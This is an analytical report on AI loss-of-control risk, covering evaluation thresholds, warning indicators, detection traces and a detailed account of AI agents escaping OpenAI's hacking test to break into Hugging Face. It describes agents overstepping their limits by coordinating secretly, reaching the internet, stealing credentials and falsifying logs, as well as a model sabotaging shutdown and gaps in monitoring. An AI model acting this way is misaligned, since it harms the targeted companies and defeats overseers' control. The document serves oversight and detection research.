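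Refusals cause a similar error. OpenAI gave Astra 60 questions on the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, with an alarm level of 80%. Astra refused to answer many of them and scored 63%, which is below the alarm level. Counting the refusals as correct answers raises the score to 90%, which is above it. OpenAI uses the higher figure as a cautious upper limit.

A test is saturated when models do so well that it can no longer tell them apart. Astra got full marks on the public test of writing attacks even at the lowest reasoning setting, so the score can't show how much further its ability extends. OpenAI has retired two older cyber tests because of saturation. New tests require deciding again where to set the threshold. The company describes this as difficult for three new biology tests, for which it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus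 a statistical baseline for one of them.

Finally, testing can itself cause the harm. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a badly run test of whether a model can spread to other computers might end with the model spreading. The breach of Hugging Face happened during a cyber test, and it was not the only case in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) refers to incidents at OpenAI and other leading developers in which models escaped during testing. A developer has to decide how securely to run a test before it knows the result, so it has to contain each new model as if the model had already passed the threshold. The safety of the test therefore relies on a forecast from weaker models.

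### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Even an accurate test is of little use if nobody acts when a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set a fixed response. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up.

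Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force since 24 February, dropped that promise. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that it would no longer abide by its commitment to pause or delay new models. The policy relies instead on a safety roadmap and risk reports, with provisions for outside review. The company now decides how to respond to an alarm when one occurs.

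Its main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. By the cost-loss rule, a pause that prevents less of the harm needs stronger evidence, and a pause by Anthropic alone might prevent little if its rivals carried on.

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, describes a second reason in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a high threshold would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it. Any institution that must report its own accidents has a similar incentive. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the changes, thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational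 goals.

Critics see the change as a broken promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats it as a matter of trust, since Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalls Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. In another comment, a reader points out that Karnofsky had written a report in favour of "if-then commitments", the kind of rule he now thinks was a mistake.

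The argument about incentives is the better of Anthropic's two reasons, because an alarm that people are afraid to raise gives no warning. But it supports a less drastic fixed response more than it supports having none. OpenAI's threshold required safeguards, which were a manageable burden, and after only a few days of tests OpenAI announced that Astra might have crossed the threshold. The argument about rivals is a weaker reason for changing course, because Anthropic already had rivals when it promised to pause, and such a promise matters only when pausing is hard. Anthropic would also bear all the losses from a pause, while other people would bear most of the losses from a catastrophe, so its own judgement at the time will tend to favour going ahead.

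A pause that bound every developer would answer the point about rivals. Alaga and Schuett proposed one in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses work on that model and similar ones and notifies the other developers, who pause similar work too. They all resume only after investigators have analysed the dangerous ability and suitable precautions are in place. The arrangement could be voluntary, contractual, run by a shared auditor or required by law. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous abilities.

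Agreeing in principle to pause doesn't settle which abilities are dangerous enough to justify a pause, and Alaga and Schuett leave that threshold open. They want it high because pauses are disruptive, but low enough to catch dangerous models. They also warn that competitors who agree to pause at the same time may violate antitrust law. OpenAI's alarm of August 2026 did not oblige any other developer to act, and OpenAI is now rewriting the framework that contains its own threshold.

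## Signs of lost control in running AI systems

Capability tests show what a model could do. Once an agent is working inside a company, the people responsible for it also need to notice when they start to lose control of it. In 2026, one group proposed types of behaviour to watch for, and another proposed traces that such behaviour might leave in public or partly public data.

### Seven indicators

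The Institute for Security and Technology's proposal, published in February, adapts a method that American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. Analysts decide in advance which developments would point to an attack, then look for evidence of them. The institute chose seven indicators, drawing on four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy experts, as well as follow-up interviews and two crisis simulations.

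| Indicator | What the AI system does | What an observer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursues goals its operators don't share while appearing to cooperate | Gaps or contradictions in its written reasoning, invented justifications |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable people or weak oversight | Different behaviour towards people who are easier to influence |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs through misstatements or omissions | Different answers in tests and in real use, or to different kinds of user |
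| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | Hidden errors, a return to old behaviour after a safety update |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, tools or data beyond its limits | Unusual permission requests, unexpected network connections |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues a wrong goal that looked right in training | Failures in new settings, obeying the letter of an instruction but not its purpose |
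| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becomes less truthful or less safe after release | Unlogged changes to the model, slow shifts in the quality of its answers |

Words such as "scheming" are shorthand for patterns of behaviour. They don't settle whether an AI system has intentions.

Goal misgeneralisation is the least obvious of the seven. Researchers trained a program to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the middle, the program ignored it and kept going right. In training, going right and collecting the coin had looked the same, so nobody could have seen the mistake until the coin was moved.

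The Institute for Security and Technology finds that all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments, academic research and real use. In an experiment by Palisade Research, for example, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Such results are a good reason to take the indicators seriously, but another example of a behaviour that already occurs regularly provides little warning.

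### Warning levels without actions

The institute also proposed a scale of warning levels, modelled on systems such as Britain's terrorism threat levels.

| Level | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indicators observed in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indicators observed only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator; the behaviour remains sporadic |
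| 3, high | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system; or indicators that become more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; or systems that can operate outside their limits and actively undermine safeguards |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms have failed, corrections don't work and harm is occurring at scale; or a system has pursued misaligned goals on its own, with effects that spread through connected systems or critical infrastructure |

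The Institute for Security and Technology takes no position on the current level, but its evidence rules out levels 0 and 1 because the institute has found every indicator in real use.

The criteria are also hard to apply. In 2025, a coding assistant wiped a company's database, then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the damage and falsely claimed that the deletion was irreversible. Stix and colleagues put this case in their lowest grade, deviation, while the institute sees deception, self-preservation and scheming in it. It is unclear whether all of the first criteria listed for level 4 must hold. If one is enough, this single accident, which people quickly contained, counts as "severe". If all are necessary, it counts as level 3, which requires only two or more indicators in one system.

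Counting indicators is a weak test because the categories overlap. One attempt to cover up a mistake can count as deception, self-preservation and scheming at once, so three indicators may be only one piece of evidence. The scale also has no period after which old incidents stop counting and no rule for lowering the level.

The scale's most serious gap is that it assigns no action to any level. The institute hopes the scale will help companies and governments agree on responses in advance, but it leaves those responses to them. A company that hears the level has risen from 3 to 4 doesn't know whether to pause its agents, call a regulator or carry on. CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws is more useful here because each entry gives federal agencies a deadline for fixing the flaw. The institute warns that by level 4 the systems may already be in wide use, and that at the highest levels people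 may have too little time to contain them. Companies would therefore need to attach most of the actions to levels 2 and 3.

### Twelve traces

Outsiders usually can't examine an AI company's logs. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked what outsiders could detect without that access. They drew on open-source intelligence (the analysis of public information such as company filings and social media) and on the methods security analysts use to study hackers. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 specialists from fields including AI security, cybersecurity operations, nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigations.

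The work centers on two threat models. In the first, a "power-seeking agent" escapes its developer and gathers resources. For example, an agent in a developer's research network spends weeks obtaining extra computing power through plausible requests. It uses compromised credentials to copy its weights, the numbers that make up the model, to outside servers. By the time researchers try to isolate it, several copies are running elsewhere.

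In the second threat model, "institutional compromise", an institution deliberately gives an agent access to important systems. Bollinger and colleagues give the example of a defence ministry that lets an agent manage military supplies. The agent pursues efficiency, reroutes supplies on its own judgement and gives explanations that satisfy its overseers. Six months later the ministry can't easily override it, and the weaknesses it has created are discovered only in combat. They consider this the more urgent threat because today's AI systems already have the abilities it requires.

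They rated 12 traces for feasibility (how reliably an analyst could detect each one with today's open-source methods) and value (how much each would reveal).

| Trace | Feasibility | Value | Threat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in which users report manipulative or disobedient AI behaviour | High | High | Both |
| Work far beyond the task, or great skill applied to a trivial goal | High | High | Both |
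| Network traffic to the companies that run AI models | Medium | High | Power-seeking |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is really doing | Medium | High | Institutional |
| Unexpected outside connections or copies | Low, or high with regulators' access | High | Power-seeking |
| Purchasing records, budgets and filings that show an institution drifting | High | Medium | Institutional |
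| Public code changes, leaked keys and unapproved AI tools | High | Medium | Both |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium | Both |
| Security weaknesses at companies that sell AI agents | Medium | Medium | Institutional |
| Habits in how agents set up websites and servers | Medium | Medium | Power-seeking |
| Odd chains of decisions, such as a whole attack carried out without outside help | Medium | Medium | Power-seeking |
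| Continuous activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low | Both |

Bollinger and colleagues call the ratings working assessments, and some rest on very few interviewees: three assessed the behavioural signs and four the technical infrastructure. All three who assessed behaviour doubted that timing was a reliable sign, partly because a capable agent could limit its activity to office hours. The interviewees on infrastructure were more favourable about timing and suggested looking for round-the-clock activity and for posts written within a millisecond. One agent had worked on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break, but its successors could easily pause at night.

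Network traffic seems to be the most overrated trace. Most powerful agents rely on models that run in a few companies' data centres, so each step of an agent's reasoning produces a request to one of those companies. One interviewee called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". But the traffic shows only that a program is using a model, which millions of legitimate programs also do. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that volume alone is therefore not a reliable signal. An agent that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware sends no such requests, although interviewees thought that models on consumer hardware were still too weak to be much of a threat.

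The interviewees also disagreed about detection methods. One preferred anomaly detection, while a security engineer had found signatures written by people more effective. The engineer had spent years trying to flag abnormal server behaviour automatically and said "we never really succeeded at that". A company could draw on both views by writing narrow rules for a few specific acts, such as an agent editing its own logs, without trying to define all normal behaviour.

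### Where the comparison with hackers breaks down

Security analysts interpret an attack partly through what they know of the attacker's aims. When they discover a new Russian-backed group, they can draw on decades of writing about what Russia wants. They would have no such background for an escaped AI agent, and one interviewee compared the situation to an alien invasion. Several interviewees discussed a case in which an agent responded to a rejected code change by attacking the reviewer's reputation. Bollinger and colleagues think the problem is smaller for an agent inside an institution, because investigators know its task, its permissions and who is supposed to supervise it.

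Such an agent also skips the steps by which security staff usually recognise a break-in. It already has a valid account and uses approved tools, so investigators may find no stolen password or malicious file. They have to judge instead whether its authorised actions make sense for its task. Human criminals often buy passwords and tools on illegal marketplaces, where investigators may spot them, but an agent that carried out a whole attack alone would leave no such trail.

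An agent might also acquire what it needs within hours, whereas a human campaign often unfolds over weeks. Investigators must work out what is causing strange behaviour, as well as who is responsible. The behaviour may come from a fault in the AI system, a human who has hijacked it, ordinary work in unusual conditions, or a publicity stunt. Bollinger and colleagues cite a social network marketed as only for AI agents, where later analysis suggested that people ran or directed many of the accounts.

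Even developers do not fully understand how their models reach decisions, so an analyst who interprets a model's behaviour through human motives may mistake harmless optimisation for malice, or overlook harmful behaviour that doesn't resemble anything a person would do.

One software engineer concluded in an interview that companies should monitor agents and people in the same way instead of trying to tell them apart. This seems right for the first response, because a company should block an account that is copying customer data whoever or whatever is using it. The cause matters more afterwards. Changing the password may be enough if a thief stole it, but if the agent itself misbehaved, other copies of the same model may have the same fault, including copies at other companies. A company that sells an agent to hundreds of clients could see such a pattern, but no single client could.

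### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the best-developed project for detecting signs of lost control in running AI systems. Its Loss of Control Observatory collects AI conversations and action logs that users have posted publicly, and searches them for signs of scheming, such as an AI system ignoring instructions, getting around safeguards or deceiving users. Because it collects transcripts continuously, it doesn't depend on anyone filing an incident report.

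According to Bollinger and colleagues, the Observatory analysed more than 183,000 transcripts and identified 698 credible incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last. In one incident, a model kept up a deception for months, and in another, a model got around its restrictions by deceiving a second model. Tommy Shaffer Shane, the lead author of the Observatory's report, advised Bollinger and colleagues, so their praise for its method is not independent.

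The incidents make up about 0.4% of the transcripts, but the rate of scheming in ordinary use is probably much lower, because people post conversations when something striking happens. The total also depends on how carefully the researchers checked each case. If they had wrongly accepted 0.2% of harmless transcripts, those errors would account for more than half of the 698 incidents.

The increase is more interesting than the total, but it has several possible explanations. If people used agents three times as much in March as in October, the rate per use rose only about 1.6-fold. People may also have become more eager to post examples as the subject attracted attention. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know how many tasks the agents carried out each month. AI companies have that figure, but the Observatory presumably does not.

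Bollinger and colleagues note that the transcripts are not evidence of AI systems operating on their own in the wild. A transcript is a lagging indicator for the user who posted it, because the deception has already happened. It could still be a leading indicator for other users of the same model if someone passes it to the developer, who then acts on it.

### Seven signs compared

The table compares seven signs that matter most to someone who might have to stop an agent. The second column draws mainly on Bollinger and colleagues. The lead times, harmless explanations and responses are inferred from how each sign arises, because neither proposal gives them sign by sign.

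| Sign | Who can see it | Possible lead time | Harmless activity that looks the same | Response it could justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected outside connections | The company running the agent, its cloud provider, sometimes outsiders through public internet records | Minutes to days, if data has not yet left | Software updates, a newly approved tool | Block the connection and check the run |
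| Unauthorised credentials or computing power | The company's security staff, the cloud provider | Hours to weeks | An engineer lending the agent a key, a large job that expands automatically | Cancel the credential and limit spending |
| Copying of a model | The developer, the cloud providers at either end | Until the transfer finishes | Backups, a move to new servers | Stop the transfer at once and isolate both machines |
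| Tampering with logs | Anyone with a second record that the agent can't alter | Unknown, as earlier actions may be missing from the log | Routine deletion of old logs | Stop the agent and investigate from the second record |
| Communication between agents | The company, if it records their messages and shared files | Hours to days before they act together | Agents sharing a job as intended | Close any unapproved channel and read the messages |
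| Concealment in outputs | Users and reviewers who can compare the agent's account with its actions | Minutes to months | Honest mistakes, short summaries | Check the full record and require approval for further actions |
| Work far beyond the task | Users and reviewers | Often none, if the extra work is itself the harm | Vague instructions, ordinary thoroughness | Remove permissions the task doesn't need |

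A company can sometimes create lead time, for example by limiting the speed of outgoing traffic. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte. An agent could copy them over a connection of one gigabit per second in about 2.2 hours, and at night it might finish before anyone noticed. If the company limits outgoing traffic to a tenth of that speed, the copy takes about 22 hours, so an alarm in the first hour would leave most of a day to respond.

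When an AI agent goes far beyond its task, there may be no time to act on a warning. In December 2025, an Amazon coding agent given a routine bug fix deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The damage had already begun by the time anyone could see that the agent had done too much. Limits on what it could delete would have helped more than a better alarm.

Concealment is hard to detect because the reviewer needs a record of what really happened. A model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor, since models do not always write down the considerations that drive their actions.

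Most of these signs are visible mainly to the company running the agent, the developer or a cloud provider. Bollinger and colleagues accept that public information alone can't reveal lost control in real time or with high confidence, but they think it can show trends and strengthen the case for giving regulators access to private data. One interviewee thought it "deeply unlikely" that companies would share such data voluntarily.

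### Signs that are nearly always present

The value of a sign depends on how much more often it appears in real cases than in harmless ones. Bayes' theorem can express this in odds:

odds after the sign = odds before × (frequency in real cases / frequency in harmless cases)

Suppose 1 run in 10,000 gets out of control. The agent works far beyond its task in 90% of those runs, but also in 30% of harmless ones, because coding agents often do more than their users ask. Seeing an agent do this only triples the odds that its run is out of control, so the chance is still about 3 in 10,000. Now suppose an agent tampers with its logs in 20% of out-of-control runs and in 1 in 10,000 harmless ones. Seeing tampering raises the odds 2,000-fold, so the chance that the run is out of control is about 1 in 6. That would usually justify stopping the agent, but a company that watched only for tampering would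 miss four out of five out-of-control runs.

These figures are invented, but they cast doubt on the high rating that Bollinger and colleagues give to work far beyond the task. They asked interviewees how to distinguish an AI system acting alone from a human attacker using AI. A human might disguise one function in a malicious program, for example, while an AI system might disguise the whole program because it doesn't get tired. A company that runs its own agents instead needs to distinguish an agent that is out of control from one that is working properly, and neither gets tired.

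A company can make a common sign more informative by reducing its harmless causes. An unfamiliar connection means little if agents may connect to any website, but is worth checking if they may connect only to 20 approved addresses. Planted credentials should work for monitoring agents too. For signs that remain common, such as small deceptions, the company can detect a change in their rate with a method such as CUSUM.

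### No catastrophe to learn from

Nobody can say what share of real losses of control these signs would catch, because no confirmed catastrophic case exists. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered estimating the risk by assigning a probability to each step of a scenario, as analysts do for some cyberattacks. They rejected the method because there is no established way to divide a loss of control into steps, there are no past catastrophes to count, and tests of how models tend to behave are still immature.

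The smaller cases are also not being counted. One expert Bollinger and colleagues interviewed said that security operations centres do not record whether an attack involved AI, because knowing this makes no difference to stopping the attack. When Bollinger and colleagues published in June 2026, they knew of no confirmed incident they could check their traces against. The agent escapes that became public the following month provided some real cases, though not catastrophic ones.

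Companies can test their monitoring by staging escapes, as Bollinger and colleagues recommend. If a company runs 20 exercises and its monitoring catches the agent every time, it can be 95% confident that the monitoring would catch more than about 86% of escapes like the ones it staged. The monitoring could still miss an agent that behaves in a way nobody thought to rehearse.

### When control slips away gradually

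Both proposals acknowledge that people may lose control without any dramatic event. As an agent proves useful, its supervisors check its work less carefully, lose track of what it has changed and let it make decisions they never meant to hand over. The agent need not deceive anyone or break any rule. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that in such cases someone has to monitor the supervisors as well as the agent. They cite reports of military officers who were formally in charge of each targeting decision but approved a system's output in as little as 20 seconds, leaving them little time to examine it.

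Carlucci and colleagues studied how control might be lost at an AI developer whose agents write code and manage infrastructure. They constructed a typical developer from public documents instead of examining a particular company. Many standard methods for analysing accidents start from a triggering event, but a gradual loss of control may not have one. For example, a developer might grant its agents a series of exceptions to its access rules, each reasonable on its own. Reviewers check individual code changes, but the documents don't identify anyone responsible for checking the combined effect of the exceptions.

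Delays can also make a sound safeguard ineffective. Carlucci and colleagues point to a 30-minute delay in monitoring, during which an agent that acts every 10 seconds would take 180 actions. The published frameworks don't say who has the authority to pause or restrict the agents. Developers may have settled this privately, but an outsider with a warning would not know whom to contact.

A company could look for gradual loss of control by planting known errors among an agent's proposals and counting how many its reviewers catch. If they caught 18 out of 20 in January and only 9 out of 20 in June, supervision has become weaker, even if the agent has done nothing wrong. The company could then give each reviewer fewer proposals to check, or take back some of the agent's permissions, before a real error gets through. It could also track how long reviewers spend on each approval and how often they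 reject proposals, but these figures are a worse test because they are ambiguous. Fewer rejections may mean that the agent has improved.

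## How the AI agent escapes of 2026 were noticed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model, and OpenAI meant them to work alone and without internet access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack.

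The three investigators, from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days without payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they did not examine how the company investigated the incident. OpenAI is therefore the main source on why its warnings failed.

The table lists the main signs, with times in UTC. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report.

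| Date in 2026 | Sign | Who could see it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents leave each other notes on a shared server and use other people's Hugging Face accounts | OpenAI and Hugging Face, in their logs | Neither company is known to have reacted |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An OpenAI team that also saw the notes | The leaders in charge of incidents did not grasp it |
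| 27 June | A scan of OpenAI's research network sets off an alert | On-call staff | They trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | The shared server is down, and has an unauthorised administrator | Incident responders | They rebuild it, and testing resumes on 7 July |
| 6 July | Three attempts to reach outside addresses fail | Anyone reading the server's logs | OpenAI reports no response |
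| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | OpenAI | OpenAI reports no alert until 19 July |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face computer gives up secret credentials | Hugging Face's security tools | Tools produce signals, but not an urgent alarm |
| 13 July | The signals add up to an intrusion | Hugging Face's security staff | They cut the agents off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | Everyone | OpenAI asks whether its own data is affected |
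| 19 July, 12:03 | Internal accounts behave oddly at OpenAI | OpenAI's security staff | They begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials match | Both companies | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | Everyone | |

### Two months of signs at OpenAI

An agent that lacked a file it needed for a training task left the first message on the shared server, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to add their own. By 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet, and at about the same time an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden access.

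That was more than six weeks before the intrusion, which is a long lead time in computer security. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July server failure did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. The company has not explained why the team's observation did not reach them.

Hugging Face might also have noticed unusual activity in May. In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them from 13 May to send unusual files to the company's servers. *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes his view that catching this in May could have prevented the July attack. Other researchers agreed that the activity looked like a search for weaknesses,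 but there is no evidence that it led to a breach. A few odd files from two ordinary accounts would have been a weak signal for Hugging Face, while OpenAI had a much stronger one because it could see that the accounts did not belong to its agents.

The response to the 27 June alert is harder to excuse, because the alert reached people who could act. A monitoring tool detected something scanning OpenAI's research network for ways into other machines. Responders worked out that agents in an ExploitGym test were using the shared server as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

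OpenAI does not give their reasons. A plausible one is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so a scan looked like a benign trigger. But the test did not allow agents to cooperate or to use the server in this way. A test can also be stopped with little loss and restarted later, so by the cost-loss rule even a small chance of a serious breach would have justified stopping it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Better detection would have helped with the missed signs, such as the notes of 12 May, but would have done little on 27 June, when staff already had a correct alarm and a largely correct explanation of it.

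On 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had brought down the server, responders found the unauthorised administrator and treated it as a security incident. They took the server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and told the software's maker about the flaw. These steps had the side effect of wiping the message board. The response was good by the standards of ordinary computer security, but it did not address the agents' behaviour. The agents went back to the same tasks on 7 July and were on the internet again within about a day.

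The three failed attempts on 6 July were near misses in the strict sense. They came 35 hours before the first successful attempt and showed that agents were still trying to escape after the repair. A rule to keep the tests suspended after any such attempt might have prevented everything that followed.

OpenAI could also have identified the riskiest tests in advance. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board in July, which made an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. OpenAI had the list of unsolved tasks in its own results, so it could have removed those tasks or watched their runs more closely.

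Other signs built up slowly. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that, as training went on, agents probed their surroundings more often and serious cases of unauthorised communication became more frequent. A method such as CUSUM could detect such a rise, but only if someone counts the cases during training, and OpenAI counted them afterwards.

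### When the escape began

The published accounts give several dates for the escape. According to OpenAI's list of events, agents were on the internet on 26 May and again at 00:06 on 8 July, after the rebuild. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, another Reuters report, published in the Straits Times, puts an attempted breakout around 9 July. Hugging Face's reconstruction starts at 02:28 on 9 July, with the first action its investigators could recover. The intrusion at Hugging Face began at 04:38 on 11 July, so the lead time between the escape and the intrusion could be 45 days, 76 hours or 50 hours.

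The smaller differences between the accounts matter less. OpenAI dates the first message on the new board to 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues place it that evening and warn that their times may be slightly off. On 9 July agents took over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for the later attack. OpenAI dates the first command there to 08:30, but according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face's investigators found commands with full administrator rights from 04:01. Either way, the Modal customer could in principle have seen the agents two days before Hugging Face did.

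The same Reuters report also includes signs that OpenAI's technical report does not describe in the same way. Three sources said staff had found notes with instructions on how agents could get free of the company's restrictions, and one said monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters could not establish whether these events were connected to the July escape. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the article contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

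### Whether an alert waited over the weekend

Agents obtained the first secrets from a Hugging Face computer before dawn on Saturday, 11 July 2026, and ran their first command there at 16:07. According to noze, a stolen credential gave them administrator rights over several groups of internal machines at 22:43. The last action investigators recovered was at 14:14 on Monday, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. By then the agents had been inside for about 58 hours.

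Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published that Thursday, dates the detection to "earlier this week" and says the intruder moved between systems over a weekend. The repairs it lists include a change to make serious signals page a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", so serious alerts had probably not been reaching anyone on weekends.

That is suggestive, but Hugging Face has not said that an alert sat unread. The company published a fuller reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to noze's summary of it, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nothing connected them, so their urgency was never raised. On that account, there were many minor alerts and no urgent one that could have sat unread until Monday. It is therefore fair to say that evidence of the intrusion was available during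 the weekend but did not lead to a response in time.

If an urgent alert went unanswered over the weekend, Hugging Face needed someone on call. If the system never raised one, an on-call engineer would not have been notified, and the company first needed a better rule for combining weak signals. Hugging Face says it has improved both its detection and its alerting.

About 18 hours passed between the first leak of secrets and the point when the agents gained administrator rights over several groups of machines. If the first signals had woken a responder on Saturday, that person would have had most of the day to cut the connection.

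Hugging Face still did well to detect the intrusion. It uses language models to sort its security data, and it found the intrusion by correlating several signals. Its investigators later recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents, 7,677 of them on the Saturday, or about five a minute. Most of the actions accomplished nothing. Hugging Face's engineers wrote, in passages reproduced in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, that the noise of thousands of failed attempts hid the path that worked.

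Those failures are also evidence, since an ordinary customer does not try thousands of ways to misuse a dataset service. But the company could not have seen all 17,600 actions at the time, because many took place on other companies' machines. Its investigators learned of those from logs they recovered while stopping the attack.

Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack records with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, apparently because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on the company's own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Other companies can avoid the delay caused by blocked requests if they choose and test such a model before an attack.

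### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced an attack by autonomous agents that worked from a swarm of short-lived test environments and were apparently based on a tool for security research. The company did not know which model the agents used. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents in a hacking test that month, but it first responded by asking, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data.

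OpenAI dates this query to 17 July, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists it under 16 July. Reuters' sources say the two companies first communicated about the attack on or around 20 July. The sources may have meant the first conversation about OpenAI's responsibility, which would make their date consistent with the earlier query.

The alert of 19 July came from a monitoring tool that detected unusual activity by internal accounts. Agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own research network, and the alert was not directly related to Hugging Face. Reuters' sources say staff found clues in internal logs over the same weekend. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone after 13 July, the tool would not have raised this alert, and OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn what they had done.

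Much of the damage inside OpenAI came after a correct alert, which arrived at 12:03. At 14:43 the agents were reading 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials that belonged to the company's monitoring tool. By 16:00 they had full control of one of the underlying machines. Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert.

The next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced and learned that it had already replaced two during its own investigation. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same storage account. This gave OpenAI its first good reason to think that both companies were investigating the same incident.

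Each company had held part of the evidence for several days. OpenAI had the agents' logs, and Hugging Face had records that contained an OpenAI server name, although it is not clear when anyone there noticed the name. If Hugging Face had sent a short list of such traces to the large AI developers on 16 July, OpenAI could have searched its logs for them that day. It would have discovered the agents up to three days earlier, before their attack on OpenAI's network reached its worst stage. By the time OpenAI called, Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI, according to Reuters' sources.

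### The monitors that were not running

OpenAI already had software that could have detected what the agents were doing. Its behaviour monitors check a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) and its actions for signs such as deception or attempts to get around security. They covered many of the company's main training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations from which the agents escaped.

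OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests during those tests because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. But a monitor that only reads and reports does not reduce a model's measured ability. The gap in monitoring seems to have come from history and cost. OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on coding agents rather than research work.

The agents' reasoning often explicitly addressed whether their actions were acceptable. One agent described attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential as "arguably unauthorized" before carrying on. Another called the activity clearly unethical and refused to take part. A program that searched the agents' reasoning for such statements could have found many.

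The agents' records were not completely reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched ways to falsify records of their actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified parts. All the falsifications they saw were small. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. These findings could both be true if the monitors read a different copy from the one that Wijk and colleagues examined, but neither report establishes whether they did. A company that relies on agents' records to monitor them needs at least one record that the agents can't reach.

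### The replay

In its August reports, OpenAI claimed that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. In October, it reported the results of replaying the July incident through its expanded monitoring. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach.

An alert half an hour after agents first reached the internet on 8 July would have come about 76 hours before Hugging Face lost its first secrets. OpenAI apparently counted the warning time from a later escape, perhaps one on the night of 9 July, or used a different moment for the breach.

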